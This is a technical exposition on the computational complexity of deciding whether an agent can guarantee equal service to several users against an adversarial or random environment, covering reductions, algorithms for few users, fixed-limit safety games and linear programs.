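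Finding the list is harder than checking it. The obvious method is to try every memoryless strategy of the environment. With 20 environment nodes and three edges out of each, there are 3²⁰ strategies, or about 3.5 billion, which would take 40 days to test at a thousand a second. With 30 such nodes, it would take over 6,000 years. The search can stop early if it finds a strategy that wins for the environment, but it must try them all to establish a "yes". Bianco and colleagues call their result "essentially negative" for this reason, and leave open whether methods that exploit the structure of particular games would be fast in practice.

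A "no" answer is still useful to a designer, because the list shows what goes wrong. For the alternating scheduler, the list has two entries: job 1 always calls the function twice, and job 2 always calls it once. The designer can ask whether job 1's test could really come out the same way every time. Suppose they know that the test never leads to more than two double calls in a row. They can add nodes to the graph that record job 1's recent results, remove the impossible edges, and run the check again. The answer is still "no", but in the new list job 1 makes a double call on two turns out of every three, so it makes five calls in three turns while job 2 makes three. This pattern needs memory on the original graph but not on the larger one. The designer can now see that the alternation rule causes the problem, and that excluding a few unlikely runs of results won't fix it. Allowing two turns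 in a row, as in the second variant, fixes it.

### When the limit is fixed in advance

Surprise can help the environment if the specification sets a particular limit, such as "no count difference ever exceeds 2". The theorem doesn't apply here because this requirement is neither prefix-independent nor convex. It isn't prefix-independent because three 1s at the start are enough to break it, and it isn't convex because two sequences whose differences reach 2 can have a shuffle whose difference reaches 4.

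Suppose that the environment owns one node with three outgoing edges. The first leads to a path that serves users in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, and the second to one with the order 2, 2, 1, 1. The third leads to a node where the agent serves either user once. All three routes then return to the environment's node. If the environment always takes the same edge, the agent can keep the difference within 2. But an environment with memory can take the third edge first, then the first edge if the agent served user 1 or the second if it served user 2. That user's lead then reaches 3.

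The agent can still guarantee bounded difference here by alternating between the users whenever it has a choice, which keeps the difference within a limit of 3. Chatterjee and colleagues give a similar example with budgets. With a certain starting budget, the agent can avoid running out against every memoryless opponent, but an opponent with memory can make it run out. A slightly larger budget is enough against both.

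### How much memory the agent needs

If the agent can guarantee bounded difference, it can do so with finite memory. Jurdziński, Lazić and Schmitz (2015), in *Fixed-Dimensional Energy Games Are in Pseudo-Polynomial Time*, study games in which the agent must keep several running totals within some finite bound, and count differences are totals of this kind. They prove that an agent that can win at all can keep every total, in every play, within

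(4 · |V| · M)^(2(d + 2)³),

where |V| is the number of nodes, M is the largest amount by which one edge changes a total, and d is the number of totals. For k users, it is enough to track every other user's lead over user k, so d is k − 1 and M is 1.

The definition of bounded difference allows the constant C to vary from play to play, but this result shows that an agent that can win can do so with the same C in every play. Once this limit is fixed, the agent's next choice needs to depend only on the current node and the current count differences. There are finitely many combinations of these within the limit, so finite memory is enough. The formula gives a limit far too large for a practical specification. For two users and ten nodes it is more than 10⁸⁶, whereas the lock scheduler keeps the difference within 2.

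Balance can require infinite memory even without an environment, as on the machine with two modes. If an agent with finite memory guarantees balance, it also guarantees bounded difference. Suppose the graph has n nodes and the agent has m memory states. As on that machine, any stretch of play that begins and ends at the same node in the same memory state must serve all users equally, since the environment could otherwise make it repeat forever. Cutting all such stretches out of the play so far leaves fewer than nm steps, so no count difference ever reaches nm. The agent therefore needs infinite memory for balance exactly when it can guarantee balance but not bounded difference.

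For frequency-f, even a single node can require infinite memory. Kopczyński gives the example of a node with two loops of different colours and an irrational target frequency. An agent with finite memory would eventually repeat itself, and a repeating sequence always has rational frequencies.

On the two-mode machine, an agent with finite memory could still come close to balance by making many laps per visit. Velner and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that face an environment. If some agent can guarantee balance, then for any tolerance α above zero, a finite-memory strategy can keep any two users' long-run shares within α of each other. There is also a number of steps N, the same whatever the environment does, after which this strategy keeps any two users' shares of the services so far within 2α of each other. The definition of balance doesn't require such an N, so the approximate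 guarantee can be more useful to someone who will run the system for a limited time.

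## Why is it hard to decide whether a fair strategy exists?

Trying every memoryless strategy of the environment can take thousands of years, but a cleverer method might avoid this search. The usual evidence that no fast method exists is a reduction from a problem believed to be hard. A reduction translates every instance of that problem, in polynomial time, into a game graph where the agent has a winning strategy exactly when the answer to the instance is "yes".

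These games are hard, and we can prove it by adapting a reduction that Chatterjee and colleagues devised for a related kind of game. Bianco and colleagues published a reduction to these games in 2010. Their reduction is correct, but it starts from an easy problem, so the published proof doesn't show that the games are hard.

### The published proof

The proof starts from formulas in conjunctive normal form, which are lists of clauses that must all be true. Each clause is a list of literals, at least one of which must be true. A literal is a variable or its negation. For example, "(x or y) and (not-x or y)" has two clauses with two literals each. A formula is valid if it is true under every setting of its variables.

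The game graph is a ring with one section for each variable. There is one user for each clause, plus a control user who is served once at the end of every lap. At the start of each section, the environment sets the variable to true or false by choosing one of two branches. Each branch then passes through one agent-owned node per clause. The agent can always move on with a step that serves nobody, which the model replaces with a chain that serves everybody once. If the environment's choice makes clause i true, the agent can instead move on from the node for clause i by serving user i.

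To match the control user's count, each of the other users needs exactly one service per lap in addition to the padding. If the formula is valid, any values the environment chooses during a lap make every clause true, so the agent gets at least one chance to serve each clause's user. The agent serves each user at the first chance and skips the rest, so all the counts are equal again at the end of the lap.

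Now suppose the formula isn't valid. Some setting makes a clause false, and the environment chooses this setting on every lap. The agent can never serve that clause's user, who falls one service further behind the control user each lap. The gap grows without limit, so the difference isn't bounded. Since laps have a maximum length, the gap is also always at least some fixed fraction of the steps taken, so the play isn't balanced. The agent therefore wins exactly when the formula is valid, both for balance and for bounded difference.

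### Why this doesn't show hardness

Validity is coNP-complete for formulas in general, but it is easy to decide for formulas in conjunctive normal form. Such a formula is true only when all its clauses are true, so it is valid exactly when every clause is valid. A clause that contains a variable and its negation, such as (x or not-x or y), is always true. Any other clause can be made false by making all its literals false. A computer can therefore decide validity in one pass through the formula by checking that every clause contains such a pair.

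The same shortcut solves the games in the published proof. The environment only needs to find one clause without a pair and, on every lap, choose the values that make that clause false. Because the proof reduces from an easy problem, it gives no evidence that the games are hard.

Two obvious repairs fail. One is to rewrite a general formula in conjunctive normal form first, but this can make it exponentially longer. For example, "(x₁ and y₁) or (x₂ and y₂) or … or (x₃₀ and y₃₀)" becomes 2³⁰ clauses, over a billion. The other is to avoid this growth in the usual way, by adding new variables that stand for parts of the formula. This preserves satisfiability but not validity, because the new formula is false whenever a new variable has the wrong value.

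The other repair is to start from formulas like the one with 30 brackets, in which "and" and "or" have swapped places. Deciding whether such a formula is valid is hard. *Constrained Pure Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (2016), for example, uses these formulas to prove that a question about equilibria is coNP-complete. But they don't suit the ring, because a formula of this kind is true as soon as one bracket is true, whereas the agent on the ring has to serve a user for every clause.

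No correction appears to have been published. *Quantitatively Fair Scheduling* (Bianco, Faella and colleagues, 2012), the journal version of this work, again states that the problem is coNP-complete.

### A reduction that works

Chatterjee and colleagues study games in which each edge changes several running totals, and the agent must keep every total from falling below zero, given large enough starting values. They turn a logical formula into such a game so that the agent wins exactly when no setting of the variables makes the formula true. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete, even for formulas in conjunctive normal form with three literals in each clause. The adaptation to equal service that follows is new and does not come from their paper.

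The users are the literals, so a formula with m variables has 2m users. The play consists of rounds:

1. The agent picks a clause.
2. The environment picks a literal in that clause.
3. Every user gets one service, except that the chosen literal gets two and its negation gets none.

The play then returns to the start. A round has 6m steps, including the usual padding for the two picks, which serve nobody. The graph is quick to write down. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses of three literals each, it has 360,000 edges, most of them padding.

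Each time the environment picks a literal, that literal gains two services relative to its negation. If the environment later picks the negation, it cancels this gain. For each variable v, let D(v) be the number of times the environment has picked v minus the number of times it has picked not-v. After T rounds, ignoring the padding, user v has received T + D(v) services and user not-v has received T − D(v).

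Suppose some setting makes the formula true. The environment can then win by fixing one such setting and always picking a literal that is true under it, which it can do because every clause contains one. It never picks both a literal and its negation, so no literal ever loses a lead over its negation. Only m literals are true under the setting, so after T rounds the environment has picked one of them at least T/m times. By then, 6mT steps have passed and that literal leads its negation by at least 2T/m, which is at least 1/(3m²) of the steps. In a balanced play, this fraction would tend to zero for every pair of users. The agent therefore can't guarantee balance. It can't guarantee bounded difference either, because that implies balance.

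Now suppose that no setting makes the formula true. The agent wins by keeping a setting in memory, in which every variable starts as false. In each round, it picks a clause that is false under the current setting, which always exists because the formula is unsatisfiable. The environment has to pick a literal in this clause, and that literal must be false. The agent then flips that variable in memory, which makes the literal true.

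Under this rule, D(v) is always 0 when v is false in memory and 1 when v is true. The environment can pick v only while v is false, which takes D(v) from 0 to 1, and it can pick not-v only while v is true, which takes D(v) back to 0. At the end of round T, every user has therefore been served T − 1, T or T + 1 times, not counting the padding, so no two users' counts differ by more than 2. A user's lead can rise by at most 2 during a round, so it never exceeds 4. The agent can therefore guarantee bounded difference, which implies balance.

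Chatterjee and colleagues prove this half differently, using the fact that the environment needs no memory. A memoryless environment always picks the same literal from the same clause. If its picks never contradicted each other, they would give a setting that makes the formula true. When no such setting exists, the environment must pick some variable in one clause and its negation in another, and the agent can win by alternating between those two clauses. No memoryless environment wins, so the agent has a winning strategy. Their argument doesn't provide a strategy against an environment that changes its picks. The rule with the setting in memory works against any environment and gives a specific bound.

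The problem is also in coNP, so it is coNP-complete for balance and for bounded difference. It is at least as hard for frequency-f, since balance is a special case of frequency-f. Bianco and colleagues make the same argument for frequency-f but mistakenly name bounded difference as the special case.

On the published ring, the environment could win by targeting a single clause. Here it must make choices that are consistent across all the clauses, which is equivalent to finding an assignment of truth values that makes the formula true.

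### A worked formula

The formula "(x or y) and (not-x or y) and (not-y)" is never true. The third clause requires y to be false. The first clause then requires x to be true, while the second requires x to be false. The game has four users: x, not-x, y and not-y.

The agent can read its memory off the counts, treating a variable as true when it leads its negation. Its rule then becomes:

- If y leads not-y, choose the third clause.
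- Otherwise, choose the first clause if x does not lead not-x, and the second if it does.

Only four situations can occur at the start of a round:

| Who leads their negation | Agent's clause | What the environment can do |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | x or y | pick x, and x leads; or pick y, and y leads |
| x | not-x or y | pick not-x, and nobody leads; or pick y, and both lead |
| y | not-y | pick not-y, and nobody leads |
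| x and y | not-y | pick not-y, and only x leads |

Every lead in the first column is exactly 2. When x and y both lead, each has been served once more than the number of rounds, not counting the padding, and each negation has been served once less than the number of rounds. So x is also 2 ahead of not-y, and y is 2 ahead of not-x, but no difference is larger. The agent can't achieve a smaller limit, because whichever literal the environment picks in the first round ends that round 2 ahead of its negation.

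If we drop the third clause, both remaining clauses contain y, so setting y to true makes the formula true. The environment then wins by always picking y, whichever clause the agent chooses. Each round has 12 steps including the padding, of which y gets four, x and not-x get three each, and not-y gets two. After 100 rounds, y is therefore 200 services ahead of not-y. The shares are one third for y, one sixth for not-y, and a quarter each for x and not-x.

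In that game, no clause contains not-y, so the agent clearly cannot help that user. The failure is harder to spot in "(x or y) and (not-x or y) and (x or not-y)", where every literal appears somewhere and the agent can give each user a chance of being picked. The agent still loses, because the formula is true when x and y are both true. The environment picks y from the first two clauses and x from the third, so it never picks either negation, however often the agent offers them. Adding a fourth clause, (not-x or not-y), makes the formula unsatisfiable, and the agent wins again.

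### The next move is easy to compute

The agent's rule takes little computation, because in each round the agent only reads through the clauses until it finds a false one. It can do this without first determining whether the formula is satisfiable. If it ever finds that all the clauses are true, the setting in its memory proves that the environment has a winning strategy.

An environment that follows a satisfying setting makes the agent's rule fail within m rounds, because each pick changes one variable in the agent's memory to its value in that setting, until the memory makes every clause true. The hard part is knowing beforehand that the rule will never fail. In a different environment, the agent might never reach such a setting. It would then serve everyone equally for as long as the system ran, and nobody would learn from the record that the guarantee was missing.

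### What coNP-completeness means for a designer

The result is about the worst case, and many game graphs are easy to solve. We solved the game with two jobs and one lock by hand. Satisfiability is NP-complete, but solvers often handle practical formulas with many thousands of variables. The scheduling games that designers care about may also be manageable in practice.

The reduction needs two users for every variable, so formulas with more variables produce games with more users. It therefore doesn't show that the problem is hard for any fixed number of users, such as two.

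The problem remains hard even if we set a small explicit limit on count differences. In the games above, the agent can keep every difference within 4 if the formula is unsatisfiable, but can't keep them within any limit if it is satisfiable. Deciding whether an agent can stay within 4 is therefore at least as hard as deciding unsatisfiability. Requiring bounded waits as well as equal shares doesn't make the problem easier, because the padding serves every user in every round and so bounds the waits whatever the players do.

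Looking only for memoryless strategies doesn't make the decision easier either. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that in their games it is NP-complete to decide whether the agent has a memoryless winning strategy, even when the agent owns every node. Giving the agent every node on the ring of Bianco and colleagues shows that the question is just as hard for equal service. A memoryless agent repeats the same lap forever, so it must use one setting of the variables and serve each clause's user exactly once per lap. It can do this if and only if the setting makes the formula true. Satisfiability, unlike validity, is hard for formulas in conjunctive normal form. An agent with memory can use different settings on different laps, and the polynomial-time path test decides whether it can succeed.

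It also follows that a "yes" probably has no short proof in general. The natural proof would be the agent's strategy. The rule "pick a clause that is false under the current setting" takes one line to state, but checking that it always works means checking that the formula is unsatisfiable. We could instead list every memory state and check each one. But with 100 variables there may be 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰, even though the agent needs only 100 bits to store the current one.

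If every "yes" had a short proof, the problem would be in NP as well as coNP. Because it is coNP-complete, NP and coNP would then be the same class, which most researchers doubt. Assuming that the two classes differ is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, since they could be equal even if P is smaller than both. Even if they differ, some cases have short proofs, such as the two-sentence argument that the worked formula is never true. But a designer who buys a scheduler guaranteed to give equal service can't count on getting a proof that is quick to check, though a vendor can always supply one when no such scheduler is possible.

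### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The coNP-completeness result doesn't show how much more than polynomial time the problem takes. For a more precise answer, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which satisfiability takes exponential time.

The reduction creates one environment node per clause, and a standard technique lets us consider only formulas in which the number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables. An algorithm that took less than exponential time in the number of environment nodes would therefore have contradicted the hypothesis. Under the hypothesis, trying every memoryless strategy of the environment, though slow, would have been close to the best possible method.

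This argument no longer works, because the hypothesis is false. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation. The o(n) in the title is an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. The algorithm counts all the settings that make a formula true, which is harder than deciding whether there is one. Both results come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Other researchers soon found simpler arguments, including one reported a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026).

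A conclusion can still be true after an argument for it fails. Lance Fortnow makes this point about the many results that assumed the hypothesis, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. One of these results is about finding k nodes in a graph that are all connected to one another. The obvious method tries every group of k nodes, and the hypothesis implied that no method could do much better. That may still be true, but the hypothesis can no longer be used to support it. The same goes for the search through the environment's memoryless strategies.

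The new algorithms don't provide a faster method for fair strategies in general, either. They apply to satisfiability, so we would first have to translate a game into a formula, with variables for the environment's choices and others to express that no fair path remains. OpenAI's algorithm is only a modest improvement, so even doubling the number of variables could cancel the gain on any graph of realistic size. Fortnow notes that this algorithm brings no improvement for two other well-known NP-complete problems, Subset Sum and Traveling Salesman, because translating them into satisfiability adds too many variables.

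Deciding whether a fair strategy exists is coNP-complete, since the reduction doesn't assume anything about how long satisfiability takes to solve. Only the conclusion that no polynomial-time method exists depends on the unproved assumption that P and NP differ.

There is more reason to believe this assumption than there was to believe the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces notes from about two years earlier on why people believe such conjectures. One reason is that many people have looked for fast algorithms and failed. It gives more weight to a second reason, which is that a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would give one for every problem in NP. No comparable theorem supported the conjecture that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes roughly quadratic time. This assumption has the second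 kind of support because deciding whether a fair strategy exists is coNP-complete.

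## When can the existence of a fair strategy be checked quickly?

The reduction from logical formulas creates two users for every variable and an environment node for every clause, so the games it produces have many of both. If a game has few users or few environment nodes, the check can be much faster.

When the environment has few nodes, we can test each of its memoryless strategies. Ten nodes with two edges each give 1,024 strategies, and each needs one polynomial-time path test, however many users there are. It is more common to have many environment nodes but few users. Chatterjee and Velner (2012) point out in *Hyperplane Separation Technique for Multidimensional Mean-Payoff Games* that practical problems often involve only two or three quantities but a huge number of states.

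### Two users

With two users, the agent has only one count difference to control. Let D be the number of times the agent has served user 1 minus the number of times it has served user 2. The agent has to stop D from drifting down or up, and we can treat these two goals as separate games.

Each is a mean-payoff game, in which every edge carries a number and the players compete over the long-run average. We put +1 on user 1's edges, −1 on user 2's and 0 on steps that serve nobody, and ask whether the agent can keep the average at zero or above. Then we swap the signs and ask again. Neither player needs memory in a mean-payoff game. Chatterjee and Velner report that solving one on a graph with n nodes and m edges takes O(n·m·W) time, where W is the largest absolute value on an edge, which is 1 here.

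Suppose the agent wins both games from every node. It then has a memoryless "up" strategy in the first game that ensures every loop completed during play has a total of at least zero. Removing the loops from any stretch of play leaves a path that visits no node twice, so it has at most n − 1 edges. Under this strategy, D therefore never falls more than n − 1 below any earlier value. The "down" strategy from the second game limits rises in the same way. The agent can keep D between −n and n by following the up strategy while D is zero or negative and the down strategy while D is positive.

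If the environment wins one of the two games from some node, the agent has to avoid that node. We remove it, along with every node from which the environment can force the play to reach it, and solve both games again on the remaining nodes. Each round removes at least one node, so the procedure takes time of order n²·m. The agent can guarantee equal service from the nodes that remain at the end, and from no others. We inferred this procedure from known results about mean-payoff games, and it is not a published algorithm for equal service.

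It also shows that, with two users, an agent that can guarantee balance can guarantee bounded difference too, even against an environment. On a graph with 50 nodes, the agent has to store one of at most 101 values of D, which takes seven bits.

### Balance among three or more users

With three users there are two independent count differences, so the counts can drift in infinitely many directions. Chatterjee and Velner test one direction at a time, which reduces the problem to games with one number per edge.

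For equal service, a direction is a list of weights, one for each user, that add up to zero. Each edge carries the weight of the user it serves. If all users have the same long-run share, the average weight is zero. So if the environment can force the average below zero for some list of weights, the agent can't guarantee equal service. With three users and weights of 2, −1 and −1, the average is below zero exactly when user 1's share is below one third. With weights of 1, −1 and 0, it is below zero exactly when user 1's share is smaller than user 2's.

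The converse is harder to prove. Suppose there is no list of weights for which the environment can win. The agent then plays in stages. At the start of each stage, it sets the weights to the current imbalance, so users who are ahead have positive weights and users who are behind have negative ones. It then follows a memoryless strategy under which no loop has a positive total weight.

The imbalance can be drawn as an arrow from zero, and every loop in that stage moves its tip either sideways or back toward zero. By Pythagoras' theorem, the square of the arrow's length grows by at most the square of the distance moved. The length therefore grows much more slowly than it would if every stage pushed in the same direction. Changing strategy may leave a few steps that belong to no loop. To make these steps negligible in the long run, the stages get longer, with i steps in stage i, like the growing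 rounds on the two-mode machine.

Jurdziński and colleagues calculate that the imbalance after t steps is at most of order t^(3/4), so the imbalance per step is at most of order 1/t^(1/4). Making this second bound ten times tighter takes 10,000 times as many steps.

There are infinitely many price lists, but Chatterjee and Velner prove that a finite set of whole-number lists is enough. If each edge carries d numbers, their algorithm takes time

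O(n² · m · d · W · (d · n · W)^(d² + 2d + 1)).

Balance among k users fits this setting with d = k and W = 1. We arrange the users in a ring and label each edge with its effect on each user's lead over the next user. The leads always add up to zero, so if none has a negative long-run average, all the averages are zero.

For any fixed number of users, this time is polynomial in the size of the graph, whereas the earlier method took time exponential in the number of nodes. The new algorithm is far from practical as it stands. With three users and 50 nodes, each list has three numbers, and under the proof's bound each number can be as large as 150⁴, or about 506 million. That makes over 10²⁶ lists, each with its own game to solve.

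The exponent also grows with the number of users. A better algorithm might confine the effect of the number of users to a separate factor and keep the exponent of n fixed. Chatterjee and Velner showed that such an algorithm would imply a similar one for parity games, where the winner depends on which of the numbers on the edges appear infinitely often. Whether parity games had such an algorithm was an open problem in 2012, so the better algorithm looked hard to find. Calude and colleagues found one for parity games in 2017, which removed this reason for doubt.

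### Bounded difference as a bounding game

With three or more users, an agent may be able to guarantee balance without keeping the difference bounded, so bounded difference needs a different test. The bounding games of Jurdziński and colleagues, where the goal is to keep several running totals bounded, provide one.

As before, the totals, or counters, are the other users' leads over user k. An edge that serves user a adds 1 to counter a, and an edge that serves user k subtracts 1 from every counter. If every counter stays between −B and B, no two users' counts ever differ by more than 2B. Conversely, if no two users' counts ever differ by more than C, every counter stays between −C and C.

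Jurdziński and colleagues solve these games in time (|V| · M)^O(d⁴), where |V| is the number of nodes, d the number of counters and M the largest change to a counter on one edge. *Perfect Half Space Games* (Colcombet, Jurdziński and colleagues, 2017) reduces the exponent to O(d³). For equal service with k users, M is 1 and d is k − 1, so the check for bounded difference takes time polynomial in the size of the graph for any fixed k. The coNP-completeness result therefore depends on letting the number of users grow. The polynomial bound for equal service is also an inference, since neither paper discusses equal service.

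The two-mode machine shows why a single direction is not enough for this test. Let x be user 2's count minus user 1's, and let y be user 3's count minus user 1's. The three loops change these differences as follows:

| Loop | Change in x | Change in y |
|---|---|---|
| One lap in mode A | 0 | −1 |
| One lap in mode B | 0 | +1 |
| Switching from A to B and back | −2 | +1 |

No direction works against all three loops, because the two laps cancel exactly. Balance is therefore possible on this machine, even though bounded difference is not.

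Jurdziński and colleagues use perfect half-spaces, which rank one direction above another. For example, one such half-space contains every point where x is negative, plus the points where x is zero and y is negative. They define a game that ends as soon as the play returns to a node it has already visited. At each of the agent's nodes, the environment names a perfect half-space. The environment wins if the loop's total effect lies in the part common to all the half-spaces named along that loop.

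On the two-mode machine, the environment can choose the half-space above for mode A, and the same one with y positive instead of negative for mode B. A lap in either mode lies in the half-space chosen for that mode. A round trip passes through both modes, so it must lie in both half-spaces, which means its x must be negative. The round trip changes x by −2, so the environment wins in every case.

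This short game is easier to analyse because it always ends. Exactly one player has a winning strategy, which carries over to the endless game. If that player is the environment, it follows its strategy and forgets each completed loop, which makes the counters grow without limit.

The agent counts how often each kind of loop has occurred, grouping loops by their total effect. When some effects have occurred too often, the agent looks for a half-space that contains them all, border included, and follows its strategy for avoiding loops in that half-space. If no such half-space exists, the overused effects point in enough different directions that some combination of them adds up to zero. The agent can then subtract that combination from its records without changing the totals. Jurdziński and colleagues use this method to prove their limit of (4 · |V| · M)^(2(d + 2)³) on every counter.

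The limit is polynomial in the number of nodes for a fixed number of users, but it is extremely loose. For ten nodes and two users it exceeds 10⁸⁶, while the argument with the up and down strategies gives a limit of 10. The improved algorithm of Colcombet and colleagues doesn't help much in practice either. Ignoring constants, its guaranteed running time in the same case is 30¹⁶, or about 4·10²³ steps.

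### When the tolerated difference is given

A designer usually cares more about whether the agent can keep every count difference within a specific limit, say 10, than about whether some limit exists. A specific limit is easier to check with few users because the program can track the counts explicitly.

For a given limit C, we build a larger graph whose positions combine a node with the current count differences. If we track every user's lead over user k, each lead has 2C + 1 possible values, so there are at most |V| · (2C + 1)^(k − 1) positions. Some of these already break the limit, because two users can both be within C of user k but further than C from each other. Leaving those out reduces the number of positions to |V| · ((C + 1)^k − C^k). With 50 nodes and a limit of 10, the numbers are:

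| Users | All combinations of leads | Combinations within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| 3 | 22,050 | 16,550 |
| 5 | 9,724,050 | 3,052,550 |
| 10 | about 4·10¹³ | about 8·10¹¹ |

The agent now has to solve a safety game, which means that it must avoid breaking the limit forever. We find the positions where it can't do this by working backwards:

1. Mark as lost every environment position with at least one edge that breaks the limit, and every agent position where all edges break it.
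2. Mark an environment position as lost if at least one of its edges leads to a lost position. Mark an agent position as lost if every edge either breaks the limit or leads to a lost position.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing changes.

If the starting position is unmarked, the agent can succeed by always choosing an edge to another unmarked position. The check takes time proportional to the number of edges in the larger graph. A laptop can run it almost instantly for three users, but for ten users, storing even one bit per position takes about 100 gigabytes. A shield can later use the list of unmarked positions to correct a running system.

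The lock example shows how lost positions can make an earlier position lost. Let d again be job 1's calls minus job 2's, and set the limit to 1. If d is 0 and job 1 has the lock, a double call takes d to 2 and breaks the limit, so this position is lost. If job 2 has the lock instead, a double call takes d to −2, so that position is lost too. Both of the scheduler's edges at d = 0 lead to these lost positions, so the scheduler's position is also lost.

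At d = 1, giving the lock to job 1 breaks the limit immediately. Giving it to job 2 lets the environment make a single call and return to d = 0, which is already lost. So d = 1 is lost, and by symmetry so is d = −1. With a limit of 2, the scheduler's positions from d = −2 to d = 2 all remain unmarked.

If the designer has no particular limit in mind, the program can try 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until one works, then search between the last two values for the smallest that works. Larsen, Laursen and Zimmermann (2015), in *Limit Your Consumption! Finding Bounds in Average-energy Games*, describe a similar approach for games about energy use, first checking whether any sufficient limit exists and then looking for the smallest. They also show that a strategy may need more memory to achieve a smaller limit.

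Trying larger and larger limits never ends if no limit works. With two users we can stop at n, the number of nodes, because an agent that can't keep the difference within n can't guarantee bounded difference at all. For a graph with 50 nodes, it is therefore enough to solve one safety game with 5,050 positions. With more users, a second program can search for a memoryless winning strategy for the environment at the same time. One of the two searches must succeed, but it may take a very long time.

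Fixed limits can make the problem harder when the numbers are large. *Energy Games in Multiweighted Automata*, by Fahrenberg, Juhl and colleagues, studies games in which several counters must stay between zero and fixed upper limits. Its example is a robot lawn mower with a battery and a grass container. The mower can work forever with a battery of 4 units and a container of 3, but if the container holds only 2 units, no battery is large enough.

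They cite an earlier proof that such games are EXPTIME-hard even with one counter, when the numbers in the input are written in binary. Problems this hard provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The games are this hard because a short input can describe a huge limit. A number with 31 binary digits, for example, can exceed two billion. Counting positions one by one is therefore practical only while the limit itself is small.

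Even when an agent controls every choice, checking whether it can stay within given limits may be harder than checking whether there is some limit it can stay within. Fahrenberg and colleagues prove that the first problem is PSPACE-complete when there are many counters, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP or coNP. The second can be decided in polynomial time.

### Unequal targets and further requirements

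The frequency-f requirement gives users different targets and puts larger numbers on the game's edges. If user 1 should get 70% of the services and user 2 should get 30%, we can put +3 on user 1's edges and −7 on user 2's, because seven services for user 1 and three for user 2 then add up to zero. The method for two users works as before, with W = 7.

The checking time depends on how precisely the designer states the targets. If they are whole percentages, W is at most 99. If they have six decimal places, W can be close to a million, and an algorithm whose time is proportional to W becomes about 10,000 times slower. Such an algorithm is called pseudo-polynomial because its time is polynomial in the values of the numbers but not in their number of digits.

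Researchers have looked for a polynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games for decades. *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games* (Ohlmann, 2026) presents a method that treats both players alike. Ohlmann considers it a candidate for running in less than exponential time, but leaves the proof to future work. A faster algorithm would make little difference for equal shares, because W is 1 and the existing algorithms are already polynomial in that case.

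A real scheduler often has other duties, such as eventually answering every request. Colcombet and colleagues add such requirements to games with several counters, as parity conditions. Solving these games still takes pseudo-polynomial time if the number of counters and the complexity of the parity condition are both fixed. This result covers bounded difference, since we can again use the users' leads around a ring as counters. The leads add up to zero, so if none falls below −L, none can rise above (k − 1)L.

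Combining balance with such duties is less well understood when the agent may use unlimited memory. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) lists as an open question whether any algorithm can solve the general problem, which has several long-run averages and a parity condition. Restricting the agent to finite memory makes the problem solvable but excludes some agents that could succeed, as the two-mode machine shows.

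*Galois Energy Games* (2025) gives an algorithm for a related kind of game, in which a player must reach a target without running out of any of several resources. The paper comes with two prototype implementations and a correctness proof in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the graph and exponential in the number of resources, much like the methods for equal service. No solver specifically for equal service appears to have been published, but any safety-game solver can handle the version with a fixed limit.

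### A weaker requirement that stays easy with many users

The number of users matters much less if the agent doesn't have to serve them equally. *Fair Quantitative Games* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) studies strong transition fairness, in which the designer marks some edges as fair. If the play visits the starting node of a fair edge infinitely often, the player who owns that node must also take the edge infinitely often. The agent must satisfy this condition while keeping the long-run average of the numbers on the edges above a threshold.

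Replacing each node that has fair edges with a small group of ordinary nodes makes the graph only a constant factor larger. Any solver for mean-payoff games can then handle it. Deciding whether the agent can succeed takes time O(n³·m·W), however many edges are fair. Translating the fairness condition into a more general one and using existing algorithms would take more than exponential time.

The requirement is easier to check because it doesn't specify rates. Suppose an agent earns 1 for serving user 1 and 0 for serving user 2, and both edges are fair. It can earn an average of 1 by serving user 2 at ever longer intervals. This satisfies the fairness condition, but user 2's share tends to zero. Anand and colleagues prove that the agent may need infinite memory to reach the best possible average in such games, although finite memory is enough to get arbitrarily close.

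We can also apply the same condition to the environment, as an assumption that restricts its behavior. In the lock example, we could assume that each job's test comes out both ways infinitely often. The scheduler that alternates between the jobs still fails, because job 1 can make a single call on rarer and rarer turns and a double call on all the others, while job 2 does the opposite. The shares still tend to two thirds and one third.

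Anand and colleagues prove a similar result for energy games, in which the agent must keep a running total from falling below a fixed level. Requiring the environment to take its fair edges infinitely often doesn't change the set of nodes from which the agent can win, because the environment can delay a fair edge for as long as it needs to. The assumption could help the agent only if it also limited how long or how often the environment can delay.

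## What changes when the environment is random?

A designer may know how often the environment makes each choice. In the lock example, past runs might show that job 1's test leads to a double call half the time and job 2's does so a quarter of the time. If the results are independent, the designer can ignore the possibility that job 1 makes a double call on every turn forever, because that outcome has probability zero.

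The standard model of a random environment is a Markov decision process, a game graph in which chance decides the environment's moves. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action alone determine the probability of each possible next state. The agent counts as meeting a requirement if the requirement holds with probability 1.

With the frequencies above, job 1 makes 1.5 calls per turn on average and job 2 makes 1.25. A scheduler that gives job 1 the lock with probability 5/11 each time serves both jobs equally in the long run, since 5 × 1.5 = 6 × 1.25. It needs random numbers but no memory. However, its guarantee holds only if the probabilities are correct. If job 2 actually makes a double call half the time, its share of the calls settles at 6/11, or about 55%. The rule that gives the lock to the job with fewer calls doesn't use the probabilities, so it can't fail this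 way.

### A linear program for long-run shares

We can find such strategies with a linear program. Let x(s, a) be the long-run share of steps at which the agent is in state s and takes action a, and let P(t | s, a) be the probability that this leads to state t. As on the game graph, each action has the colour of the user it serves. The shares must meet these conditions:

- For every state t, the sum of x(t, a) over all actions a equals the sum of x(s, a) · P(t | s, a) over all states s and actions a.
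- For each of the k users, the shares of the actions that serve that user add up to 1/k.
- No share is negative.

This is the system for an agent that controls every choice, except that probabilities now weight the arrivals at each state.

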